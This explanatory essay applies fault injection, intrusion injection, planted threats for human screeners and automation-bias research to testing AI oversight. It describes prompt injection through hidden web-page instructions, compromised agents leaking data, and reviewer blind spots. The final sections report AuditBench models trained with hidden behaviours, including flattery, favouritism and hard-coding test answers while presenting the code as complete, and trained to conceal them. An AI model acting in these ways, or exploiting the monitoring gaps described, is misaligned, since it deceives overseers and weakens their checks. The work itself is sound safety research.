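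This was true of 73% of the real bugs, but that figure somewhat overstates the resemblance. A test that runs a new part of the program will often catch mutants there because no earlier test had reached them. The added test caught new mutants in 94% of cases when it reached new code, but when it reached none, it did so in only 59% of cases and caught two new mutants on average.

For the other 95 real bugs, no mutant played this role. Just and colleagues examined them by hand and judged that better tools could imitate 32 of them, for instance by swapping two arguments in a function call. They saw no suitable way of imitating the other 63:

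| Kind of real bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or needlessly complicated algorithm | 37 |
| Extra code that should not be there | 7 |
| Call to a similar but wrong function | 5 |
| Mistake that depends on the surrounding code | 4 |
| Numerical error, such as overflow | 4 |
| Broken assumption, for example about how a library works | 3 |
| One specific wrong value | 3 |

One of the numerical errors was in a line that tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This is mathematically sound, but in 32-bit arithmetic 65,536 times 65,536 overflows to zero. A tool that makes small random changes to a correct line is unlikely to produce a mistake like this, which comes from a plausible but wrong idea. Most of the 37 algorithm bugs probably came from such ideas too.

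Newer tools do better. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* reports that artificial bugs from a tool called IBIR led to the detection of about 90% of the real bugs in a standard collection, compared with 73% for an established tool, PIT. But IBIR also generates about twice as many artificial bugs, which accounts for at least some of its lead. Other recent tools use machine learning to write bugs that look like real code. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) questions whether bugs that look real also behave like real ones. The two kinds of bit flip on MARS support this doubt, since they look identical but lead to very different errors.

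Mutants can still be useful for comparing safeguards, even though they leave out many real bugs. Just and colleagues automatically generated about 35,000 more sets of tests and looked at 194 real bugs that some sets caught and others missed. For 182 of these bugs, the sets that caught the real bug also caught significantly more mutants, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both sets had run. Imperfect planted cases can therefore probably help a tester judge which of two monitors is better. It is much riskier to assume that a monitor would catch the same percentage of real misbehaviour as it does of planted cases.

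### Checking the injected set

Two checks should come before any such percentage. The first is to compare the injected faults with field data, to see whether the proportions of each kind match and whether any real failures have no counterpart in the injected set. The method of Just and colleagues carries over quite well. For each real incident, testers can check whether any injected fault would have revealed the same weakness in the safeguard. For AI agents, the incidents of 2026 are only beginning to provide the necessary records.

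The second check is to remove faults that any basic test would catch. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), the journal version of Natella's experiments, calls this filtering essential for meaningful results. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 planted behaviours, and a simple keyword search would have found 720 of the 1,000, about the same share as the easy bugs in RTEMS. If the monitor flagged all 720, it caught only 180 of the other 280, so filtering out the easy cases lowers its coverage from 90% to 64%. The filter has to be independent of the monitor under test, because removing every case the monitor caught would reduce its coverage to zero however good it was.

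Filtering out easily detected faults makes sense only when the real faults had to get past tests before release. A chip that breaks in service did not have to pass any tests after it broke, so there was no reason to remove the easy faults from the Delta-4 set. A misaligned model has presumably passed its developer's safety tests, so planted behaviour that those tests would easily catch is unrealistic. Fault sets for compromised models should still include some obvious cases, because a model that an outsider alters after release may never face those tests.

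## Simulated intrusions into virtual machines

Radiation and careless programmers cause faults more or less at random, but an attacker looks for the fault that will do the most damage. The European project MAFTIA, which ran from 2000 to 2003, tried to describe accidental and malicious faults in the same terms. One of its researchers was David Powell, who had worked on Delta-4.

*Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) explains why engineers can't simply reuse their methods for accidental faults against intrusions. An attacker can use one weakness to break into every machine that shares it. Errors also tend to spread, because each successful step helps the attacker take the next one. A captured machine may behave in any way, which engineers call a Byzantine fault.

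### Attack, vulnerability, intrusion

In MAFTIA's model, an intrusion is a malicious fault with two causes. One is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in the system, such as a coding mistake or an easily guessed password. The other is an attack, a malicious act that tries to exploit the weakness. If the attack succeeds, the intrusion leaves the system in an erroneous state, for instance with an administrator's account that nobody authorised. Unless something corrects that state, a security failure will probably follow:

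attack + vulnerability → intrusion → erroneous state → security failure

Veríssimo and colleagues separate errors from failures by dividing a security policy into goals and rules. A company's goal might be to keep its customer list confidential, and one of its rules might be that only the billing program can read the list. If another program reads the list, breaking the rule, that is an error. It becomes a failure only if the list reaches someone outside the company. Without this distinction, any anomaly would count as a breach of security, and no system could tolerate an intrusion.

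The model also fits an AI agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and obeys them. The page is the attack, the agent's readiness to obey whatever it reads is the vulnerability, and the agent's takeover by an outsider is the intrusion. A misaligned AI may need no attacker, so the first part of the chain fits it badly. The rest still applies, because in both cases an agent inside the company is trying to do harm and the oversight setup has to stop it.

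### Sending attacks

Attack injection means sending hostile inputs to a system to find vulnerabilities. *Using Attack Injection to Discover New Vulnerabilities* (Neves, Antunes and colleagues, 2006) presents AJECT, a tool that does this to network servers. *Vulnerability Discovery with Attack Injection* (Antunes, Neves and colleagues) describes the steps. The tester gives AJECT a specification of the messages the server accepts, and AJECT generates a large number of attacks from it. It then sends them while monitoring the server and its replies. Unexpected behaviour suggests that an attack has triggered a vulnerability. In tests on several email servers, AJECT found several kinds of vulnerability, including one that was previously unknown.

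When such a tool finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, especially if the system has a huge number of possible states. One example is a hypervisor, the program that lets one computer run several virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer. Cloud companies rent these machines to different customers, so the hypervisor has to stop one machine from reading or changing another's memory. *IRIS* (2023), which describes a tool for attacking hypervisors with generated inputs, points out that a thorough search would have to cover every state that can result from an extremely large number of combinations of processor instructions.

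In *Security in Virtualized Systems*, Gonçalves (2025) tested Xen, a widely used open-source hypervisor, by sending about 28,000 altered requests to 26 functions, roughly two-thirds of those Xen offers to virtual machines. Many of the requests caused only superficial errors, because a request's effect depends on what the hypervisor is doing at the time. The tests did not reach the deeper security flaws.

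A tester can also plant a vulnerability and then attack it. *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* (2014) calls this a promising way to compare intrusion detectors, since the tester doesn't have to find software that is already vulnerable. But the planted vulnerabilities have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to write a working attack for each. That can be extremely difficult for software as complex as a hypervisor.

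### Starting after the break-in

*Intrusion Injection for Virtualized Systems* (Gonçalves, Antunes and Vieira, 2023) proposed putting a system directly into the state that a successful intrusion would leave, then watching what happens. This method, called intrusion injection, requires neither an attack nor a vulnerability. Flipping bits through software, as on MARS, is a similar shortcut.

Gonçalves explains the idea with a bank vault that opens with a card and a PIN. A bug in the keypad's software lets an unusually long PIN overwrite part of the vault's memory, so that the vault treats a visitor as an administrator. A tester using attack injection would try many strange PINs to find the bug. A tester using intrusion injection would change "visitor" to "administrator" directly in memory and check whether the vault detects the mismatch, blocks the door or raises an alarm. The result is useful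 even if the keypad has no such bug, since a flaw in the card reader might produce the same change.

To try this on Xen, the researchers added a function that lets a virtual machine read and write any part of the hypervisor's memory. No real system would offer such a function, and most of the states it can create would never occur in practice. The researchers started from four working exploits that others had published, because any state an exploit produces is known to be reachable.

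The researchers first checked the injections on Xen 4.6, which had the vulnerabilities that the exploits needed. They ran each exploit, injected the corresponding state separately, and compared the states and their consequences. For example, one exploit ran a command with administrator rights in every virtual machine on the computer, which left a file in each. After the injection, the same file appeared in each machine, and the same pages of memory were linked together. The other three cases also matched.

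The researchers then tested versions 4.8 and 4.13, in which the developers had fixed the vulnerabilities. All four exploits failed on these versions, but all four injections still produced the intended states. The table shows whether a security violation followed.

| What the original exploit did | Xen 4.6 | Xen 4.8 | Xen 4.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed the hypervisor | Violation | Violation | Violation |
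| Ran commands as administrator in every virtual machine | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| Gave an outsider control of the most privileged virtual machine | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Gave a virtual machine write access to a table that controls its memory | Violation | Violation | No violation |

Version 4.8 blocked the four exploits but withstood their effects no better than 4.6. Its developers had fixed the vulnerabilities that the exploits used, but an attacker who reached the same states another way could have done the same damage. By 4.13, the developers had also removed a large region of memory that virtual machines could write to and run code from, which prevented the damage in two of the four cases. A test that used only the exploits would have shown no difference between 4.8 and 4.13, because both versions blocked all four.

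The four cases are far too few to estimate coverage, but the researchers could find no other suitable public exploits. In both cases on version 4.13 that resulted in "no violation", the corrupted state was present, but the next steps of the original exploit relied on memory addresses that virtual machines could no longer use. An attacker who knew version 4.13 might have continued differently.

Gonçalves later built another injector, which changes entries in the memory tables directly instead of writing to memory byte by byte. He used it to repeat the second case in the table, and the attack again succeeded on 4.6 and 4.8 and failed on 4.13. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the state was created. The later steps of the attack were the same, so the repeat doesn't show what would happen if an attacker continued differently from that state.

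A tester simulating an intrusion has to choose the intruder's actions as carefully as the compromised state, because the damage depends on what the intruder does with its new privileges. Hardware testers don't have to plan any later actions when they flip a bit, so they can inject the fault and wait for its effects.

### Many causes, few states

Starting from the state saves work only if many different intrusions end in similar states. Gonçalves found that this was often true of two other hypervisor programs, KVM and QEMU. He classified 343 of their vulnerabilities by cause, by what the intruder becomes able to do, and by the most serious consequence. Of these, 67 gave the intruder unauthorised access to memory. They had eight kinds of cause, from faulty access control to numerical errors. The most serious consequence was leaked information in 27 cases, greater privileges in 22 and a loss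 of service in 18.

He calls the description of such a group an intrusion model. It records where the intrusion starts, which interface it uses, which component it affects, what the intruder becomes able to do, which security property this violates and what state results. He read 464 security advisories for Xen and derived more than 50 intrusion models from those about memory management. The most common ability was keeping access to a page of memory after giving it back. An AI agent whose password still works after its task has ended would have a similar ability.

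Gonçalves acknowledges that this sorting is partly subjective, because the analyst has to judge which differences matter. It also relies on past vulnerabilities, so a new kind of intrusion may not fit any of the models. His models leave out side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from things like timing, because these don't put the system into an erroneous state.

### Assuming that the model is compromised

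The main advantage for AI oversight is that a tester can measure containment without knowing how a model might be compromised. An outsider could poison the training data, alter the weights or hide instructions in a file, and there may be undiscovered routes. Several of these could produce an agent that tries to send a customer list to an outside address. The tester can reproduce this in a copy of the working environment by replacing the agent's model with one instructed to steal the list. The agent keeps its usual tools, permissions and logins, so the tester can see how the whole oversight setup responds.

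Such a test also stays usable for longer than a collection of attacks. Once developers have trained a model to ignore a hidden instruction, that instruction no longer makes the agent misbehave, so it no longer tests the monitor. The Xen exploits likewise stopped working once developers fixed the vulnerabilities, while the injected states still worked on every version. A company could use the same set of compromised agents to compare this year's oversight setup with last year's, even if the model has changed.

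The right intrusion to inject depends on the safeguard under test. To test permissions, a person could issue commands with the agent's logins. This would be a poor test of a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, because there would be none to read. Veríssimo and colleagues distinguish theft of privilege, where an intruder gains new rights, from abuse of privilege, where the intruder misuses existing ones. The Xen cases all involved theft. But an agent that is allowed to read the customer list and send email can do a lot of harm by abuse alone, and ordinary permissions would not stop it, so the test set needs cases of both kinds.

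Recovery needs testing too. Veríssimo and colleagues distinguish error handling, which repairs the state, from fault handling, which stops the cause from acting again. Restoring an agent's files from a backup is error handling. If the problem is in the weights, the restored agent will still be compromised. An injected intrusion can test whether staff think to replace the model as well, but not whether they would discover how an intruder got in, because an injected intrusion has no real point of entry.

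### States that could never occur

The injected state may be one the real system could never reach. For example, a tester might give the compromised agent a password that the real agent never sees, and the company might then spend months defending against a theft that couldn't happen. Gonçalves treats this as a central problem for the method and relies on real exploits and advisories partly to avoid it.

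But the objection matters much more when the safeguards fail than when they succeed. If they contain an agent with an extra password, they would presumably also contain the same agent without it, so an unrealistically powerful intruder is a reasonable choice for a first test. If the safeguards fail, the tester has to find out whether a real agent could get the password before treating the failure as a defect.

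The injected state may also be incomplete. A real intruder often makes failed attempts before breaking in, and a monitor might notice them. A test that starts after the break-in omits these attempts and makes the monitor look worse than it is. Conversely, a real intruder might first switch off part of the log, and if the tester leaves the log intact, the safeguards will look better than they are. Gonçalves notes that even his matched states might differ from real intrusions in timing.

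These problems limit what a tester can conclude, but they don't defeat the method, because it was never meant to estimate how likely a break-in is. If harm can come only through a breach, then:

Pr(harm) = Pr(breach) × Pr(harm | breach)

Intrusion injection measures only the probability that an agent does harm once it has been compromised. In an invented example, a compromised agent does harm in 10 of 200 test runs, or 5%. The probability of a breach may be unknown, but it can't be more than one, so the probability that a breach happens and leads to harm is at most about 5%. This bound holds only if the injected states and the agent's later actions are at least as dangerous as those in a real intrusion.

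It also covers only as much activity as one test run. If a compromised agent can make 20 such attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If permissions block an attempt without alerting anyone, the agent can try again, so testers should record whether a blocked attempt also led someone to stop the agent.

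## Human reviewers tested with planted cases

Stopping an agent often depends on a person who reads an alert or approval request and decides what to do. Testers can check people much as they check circuits and programs, by inserting a case whose right answer they already know. SAGE, the American Cold War air-defence network, did this by showing its radar operators simulated aircraft. An operator might watch a screen for eight hours without seeing an intruder, and performance tests showed that operators needed some artificial events to stay alert. Because the system created these events, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing.

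Gerald Weinberg suggested doing the same to programmers in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), and called it "bebugging". A system would add random errors to a program, keep a hidden record of them, and count how many the programmer found. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, who would know that the program contained errors and that they hadn't put them there. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained:

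real bugs in total ≈ real bugs found × (bugs planted ÷ planted bugs found)

Suppose a tester plants 50 bugs, and the programmers find 40 of them along with 24 real ones. They found 80% of the planted bugs, so they probably found about 80% of the real ones too, which would mean 30 real bugs in total, with six still hidden. But if the real bugs were harder to find and the programmers caught only 40% of them, the total would be 60, with 36 still hidden. The same formula could estimate how many harmful actions an AI agent's reviewers miss, but the estimate would again be too low if the real harmful actions were harder to catch than the planted ones.

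### False weapons at airports

Airports plant cases on a large scale with a system called threat image projection, or TIP. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was planted. Many countries require TIP, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the planted threats must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

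TIP seems to improve screeners' work as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not. Screeners also said TIP made the job more engaging.

How well the scores predict screeners' ability to find real weapons depends partly on how realistic the planted images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 planted images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some had visible artefacts, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb that seemed to float at an angle to a laptop lying flat. Others showed a scene that no terrorist would plausibly create, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

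Such images should be easier to spot than real threats, so TIP scores probably overstate real performance. But artefacts can explain only part of any gap between the two. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the planted threats, so even if they found every unrealistic one, they must still have found about 82% of the rest. The study may have missed some artefacts, though, because it could count only those that screeners consciously noticed, and screeners so rarely see a real bomb that they may not know what one should look like.

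TIP scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who do well on TIP also tend to do better on a certification test. Similarly, mutants were better for ranking sets of software tests than for predicting how many real bugs a set would catch.

Screeners found fault with 65% of the images in which the system had placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those in which it had placed one inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend planting more threats in bags. They would still plant some in trays, because screeners might otherwise pay too little attention to trays and miss a real threat.

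Reviewers of AI agents would likewise learn to recognise the plants instead of the harm if every planted request came from an unfamiliar account or mentioned a project that did not exist. A tester could avoid this by preparing a complete recorded session with one harmful step in it. Airports can similarly combine images of a threat and a bag in advance and check the result for artefacts. This works only where screeners can't see the actual bag, and a recorded session would fool only reviewers who can't compare it with the live files.

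### Covert tests with real objects

Airports also send people through checkpoints with real prohibited items, and the published results are far worse than TIP scores. US government inspectors ran such tests in 2017, and when ABC News asked whether screeners had failed 80% of the time, a source familiar with the classified report replied, "You are in the ballpark." *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, apparently from earlier covert tests.

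These figures do not show that TIP overstates detection by 60 or 70 percentage points. They come from American airports, whereas the 88% comes from a European one. Covert tests also cover more than the person at the X-ray screen, and the 2017 inspectors reported weaknesses in equipment and procedures too. *Covert Testing*, an account by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), explains that once officers consistently catch the testers' methods, the testers devise harder ones, so the failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary smugglers would succeed.

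The underlying data are also poor. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported required data on screeners' ability to identify prohibited items. The TSA itself had judged the pass rates from one of its covert programmes unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) omits the results of covert tests because the TSA considers them classified or sensitive. The large gap between the two kinds of test is still a good reason to use both. A company could plant requests in its reviewers' queue every week, and occasionally have a skilled tester try to get a harmful action through the entire oversight setup.

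### Why people miss rare cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

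Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists doing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

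A smartphone game called Airport Scanner provided data on even rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
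| Wolfe's laboratory search | 7% (half of images) | 30% (1% of images) |
| Mammograms | 12% (half of cases) | 30% (about 1% of cases) |
| Airport Scanner game | 8% (over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) |

The game compared different items, so the items themselves could explain some of its gap. The mammogram study is more convincing because it used the same cancers in both settings. However, a hospital differs from a laboratory in more ways than prevalence. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

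The radiologists were usually able to see the cancers they missed. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Psychologists explain such results with two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless cases. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. In the standard model:

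share of targets found = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of harmless cases flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between zero and one. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 finds 84% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of harmless cases. If the same reviewer becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm and c rises to 1, the figures fall to 50% and about 2%, even though the reviewer can tell the cases apart just as well as before.

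Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, but the direction seems well established for visual search.

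It is less certain that people who review AI actions would respond the same way. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include more things in it. A reviewer who rarely sees sabotage and gets no feedback might therefore start flagging harmless code. But the radiologists in the hospital study also weren't told the right answer after each case, and they missed many cancers, which is a reason not to count on this effect.

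### How planting changes vigilance

If rarity makes reviewers less vigilant, then planting many cases makes them more vigilant, and the test changes what it is supposed to measure. Yet a tester needs a fair number of cases to measure a miss rate with any precision:

cases needed ≈ 1.96² × m × (1 − m) ÷ e²

In this formula, m is the miss rate and e is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Measuring a miss rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 80 planted cases. If one case in 100 is a plant, reviewers must work through about 8,000 cases. If half are plants, 160 cases are enough, but the tester might then get a miss rate like the 12% from the mammogram laboratory instead of the 30% from the hospital.

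This is a serious problem for a company that tests its reviewers intensively for a week and then stops. It matters less if the company permanently keeps planting cases at the same rate, as airports do, because the extra vigilance is then part of the safeguard. The measured miss rate should hold as long as the planting continues and the real cases resemble the planted ones.

Becker and colleagues asked students to search screens of letters for a rare T or a rare O. They added 50 screens with a planted target, and after each one the computer showed students where the target was. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment, students looked first at shapes similar to the letter that the researchers planted more often. If a company planted only requests to leak data, its reviewers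 might get better at spotting leaks but no better at spotting sabotage, and the measured miss rate would apply only to leaks. However, T and O are simple shapes with no features in common, so planting examples from a broad category such as weapons might improve detection more widely.

Extra vigilance can also bring more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had volunteers search artificial images for targets that stood in for tumours. Adding many images with planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more targets but also flagged more harmless images, and sensitivity did not convincingly improve on the usual system, in which two people read each image. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained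 a target and false alarms also rose. A tester should therefore include harmless planted cases and report the rates of both misses and false alarms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every case whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because most of the messages confirmed that there had been no target. In the student experiments, people got feedback only after planted cases, so it reminded them that targets did appear. Planted cases without feedback also helped, though mainly with the kind of target that appeared in them most often.

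### Doctors given wrong advice

A person who approves an AI agent's actions usually reads a plausible proposal and decides whether to accept it. The task is more like that of a doctor consulting a language model than that of an airport screener searching for something hidden. Doctors who consult a model may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) is a randomised trial with doctors from several institutions in Pakistan. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes.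 The group given the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

These physicians were evidently still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows more clearly how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

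| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably far more than radiologists would accept from a product they used every day. If errors were rarer, the low-prevalence effect suggests radiologists might catch an even smaller share of them.

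These results suggest that a person's approval of an AI action is weak evidence that anyone has checked it independently. Reviewers should perhaps record their own judgement before seeing the agent's justification or a monitor's verdict, so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes. Showing them more of the model's reasoning may not help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians' answers often failed to improve, or got worse, after they read a biased response from a model. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The researchers had not planted these errors, and their estimates of the effect's size were very imprecise.

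The comparison with doctors is weak in several ways. A doctor has to produce a diagnosis, but an approver may only have to click a button, which probably makes it easier to agree without thinking. An approver can sometimes run the code in a sandbox or look up the recipient of an email, while a doctor in a trial has only a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of AI advice to doctors have used static written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A diagnostic score also doesn't show whether the doctor noticed the error, so it isn't a miss rate. A misaligned model might also choose the actions its reviewers were least likely to question, and the researchers in these trials didn't choose errors that way.

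A company could avoid most of these weaknesses by running a similar trial on its own reviewers. It might plant the same harmful request in many queues and randomly choose which reviewers also see a reassuring explanation from the agent. The difference in approval rates would show how much the explanation sways reviewers, and the approval rate without it how often they miss the harm anyway.

### Deceiving reviewers

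A planted case works only if reviewers don't recognise it, so the method involves some deception. The researchers in the hospital study asked the radiologists for written consent in advance but didn't tell them which cases would be false. They invented the patients' names, kept the planted cases out of official records, and revealed a plant only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images from the start, because they thought a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. A company can likewise tell its reviewers that it plants cases, but not when. It must also make sure that approving a planted request never triggers the harmful action.

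Some researchers have deliberately told people that they missed targets that were never there. This can make people more vigilant, but a company that did it to its reviewers would teach them to see harm in harmless actions and give them good reason to distrust its feedback once they found out. Disciplining a reviewer over a low score on unrealistic planted cases would also be unfair. Reviewers who know that some cases are planted may dismiss a real attack as another test, so the company should require the same response to both and reveal a planted case only after the reviewer has acted.

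## AI models with planted behaviours

Airports and hospitals test people by slipping single test cases into their queues. Testers can also plant a fault in an AI model itself, by training the model to have an unwanted tendency such as favouring one country's interests. The tendency is stored in the model's weights and shows only when a conversation brings it out. Testers then ask an auditor to work out what it is before a company puts the model to work. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

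### Planting 14 behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that merely returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution.

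The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 demonstration conversations, written to bring out the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These models behaved as the documents described when the researchers later told them that they were PRISM-4.

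Many of the models would describe their planted behaviour when asked, which made the auditor's job too easy. The team therefore trained them not to confess. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another AI model rewrote those answers to leave the confession out. The milder kind of training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stronger kind, called KTO, also taught them to avoid the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confessing gives 56 models.

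### How the investigator did

A human team can audit a model for a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run, the agent questioned one of the 56 models until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the guesses correct. Each set of tools was tested in 16 runs per model, or 896 runs in total.

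This scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up all ten guesses. Every model in the collection also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate.

The team tried 13 sets of tools. These are the results for six of them:

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
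| Conversation, plus answers from a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated tester of AI behaviour | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus batches of answers whose opening words the tool had supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus batches of messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus batches of plain text that the model had continued | 58.0% |

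For the last three tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

Success depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder confession training, and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. Since the four groups are the same size, it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. The hardest group combined demonstrations with the stronger confession training. In that group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

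This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw tends to write similar text when it continues a passage, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has never read a description of its flaw.

### Good tools that didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked an AI model that knew the planted behaviour whether the outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on tests like this but hardly helped the investigator, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

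One reason is that the investigator often did not use its tools. One version of a tool let it ask the model to continue plain text, but it had to write the prompts itself. In two-thirds of runs with this version, it never used the tool. It succeeded in only about 15% of this version's runs on the document-trained behaviours that the batch version uncovered reliably.

Tools could also mislead the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty means adding to its internal activity a pattern that the researchers associate with honest answers. Steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued them. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, apparently because it relied on the summaries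 and asked the model far fewer questions of its own.

Finally, a clue is much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

Testing a tool alone therefore leaves out the investigator who uses it, just as testing a monitor alone leaves out the people who read its alerts. The size of the gap depends on both the tool and the investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues think it may narrow as agents become more capable.

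### Clues left by the planting

The model that favours Anthropic researchers shows how this kind of test can go wrong. The investigator rarely found the behaviour through conversation. But when a tool made the model write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and correctly identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder confession training.

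This was good detective work, but the clue came from the training examples, which featured many Anthropic researchers. A model that had developed a similar bias in some other way might not have produced that clue. Airport screeners get the same advantage when planted X-ray images contain visible artefacts.

Arcadia Alignment's informal research note, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, measured how often such traces appear. The researchers collected 18,584 texts from smaller AuditBench models trained on documents. They hadn't identified the models as PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the texts mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked about a time when efficiency had harmed ethics, one model described the development of PRISM-4.

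The note also reports broken reasoning in these smaller models. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had trained them without reasoning, which probably explains the damage, and that the main results came from the larger Llama models. This reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether leaked training text makes the audits easier. Independent researchers who replied to Arcadia Alignment said that a tool that looks for such text had raised the average detection rate on AuditBench to 73%, the highest so far. They warned that future deceptive models wouldn't leak text in this way. If they are right, that score may be one of the benchmark's least informative about real audits.

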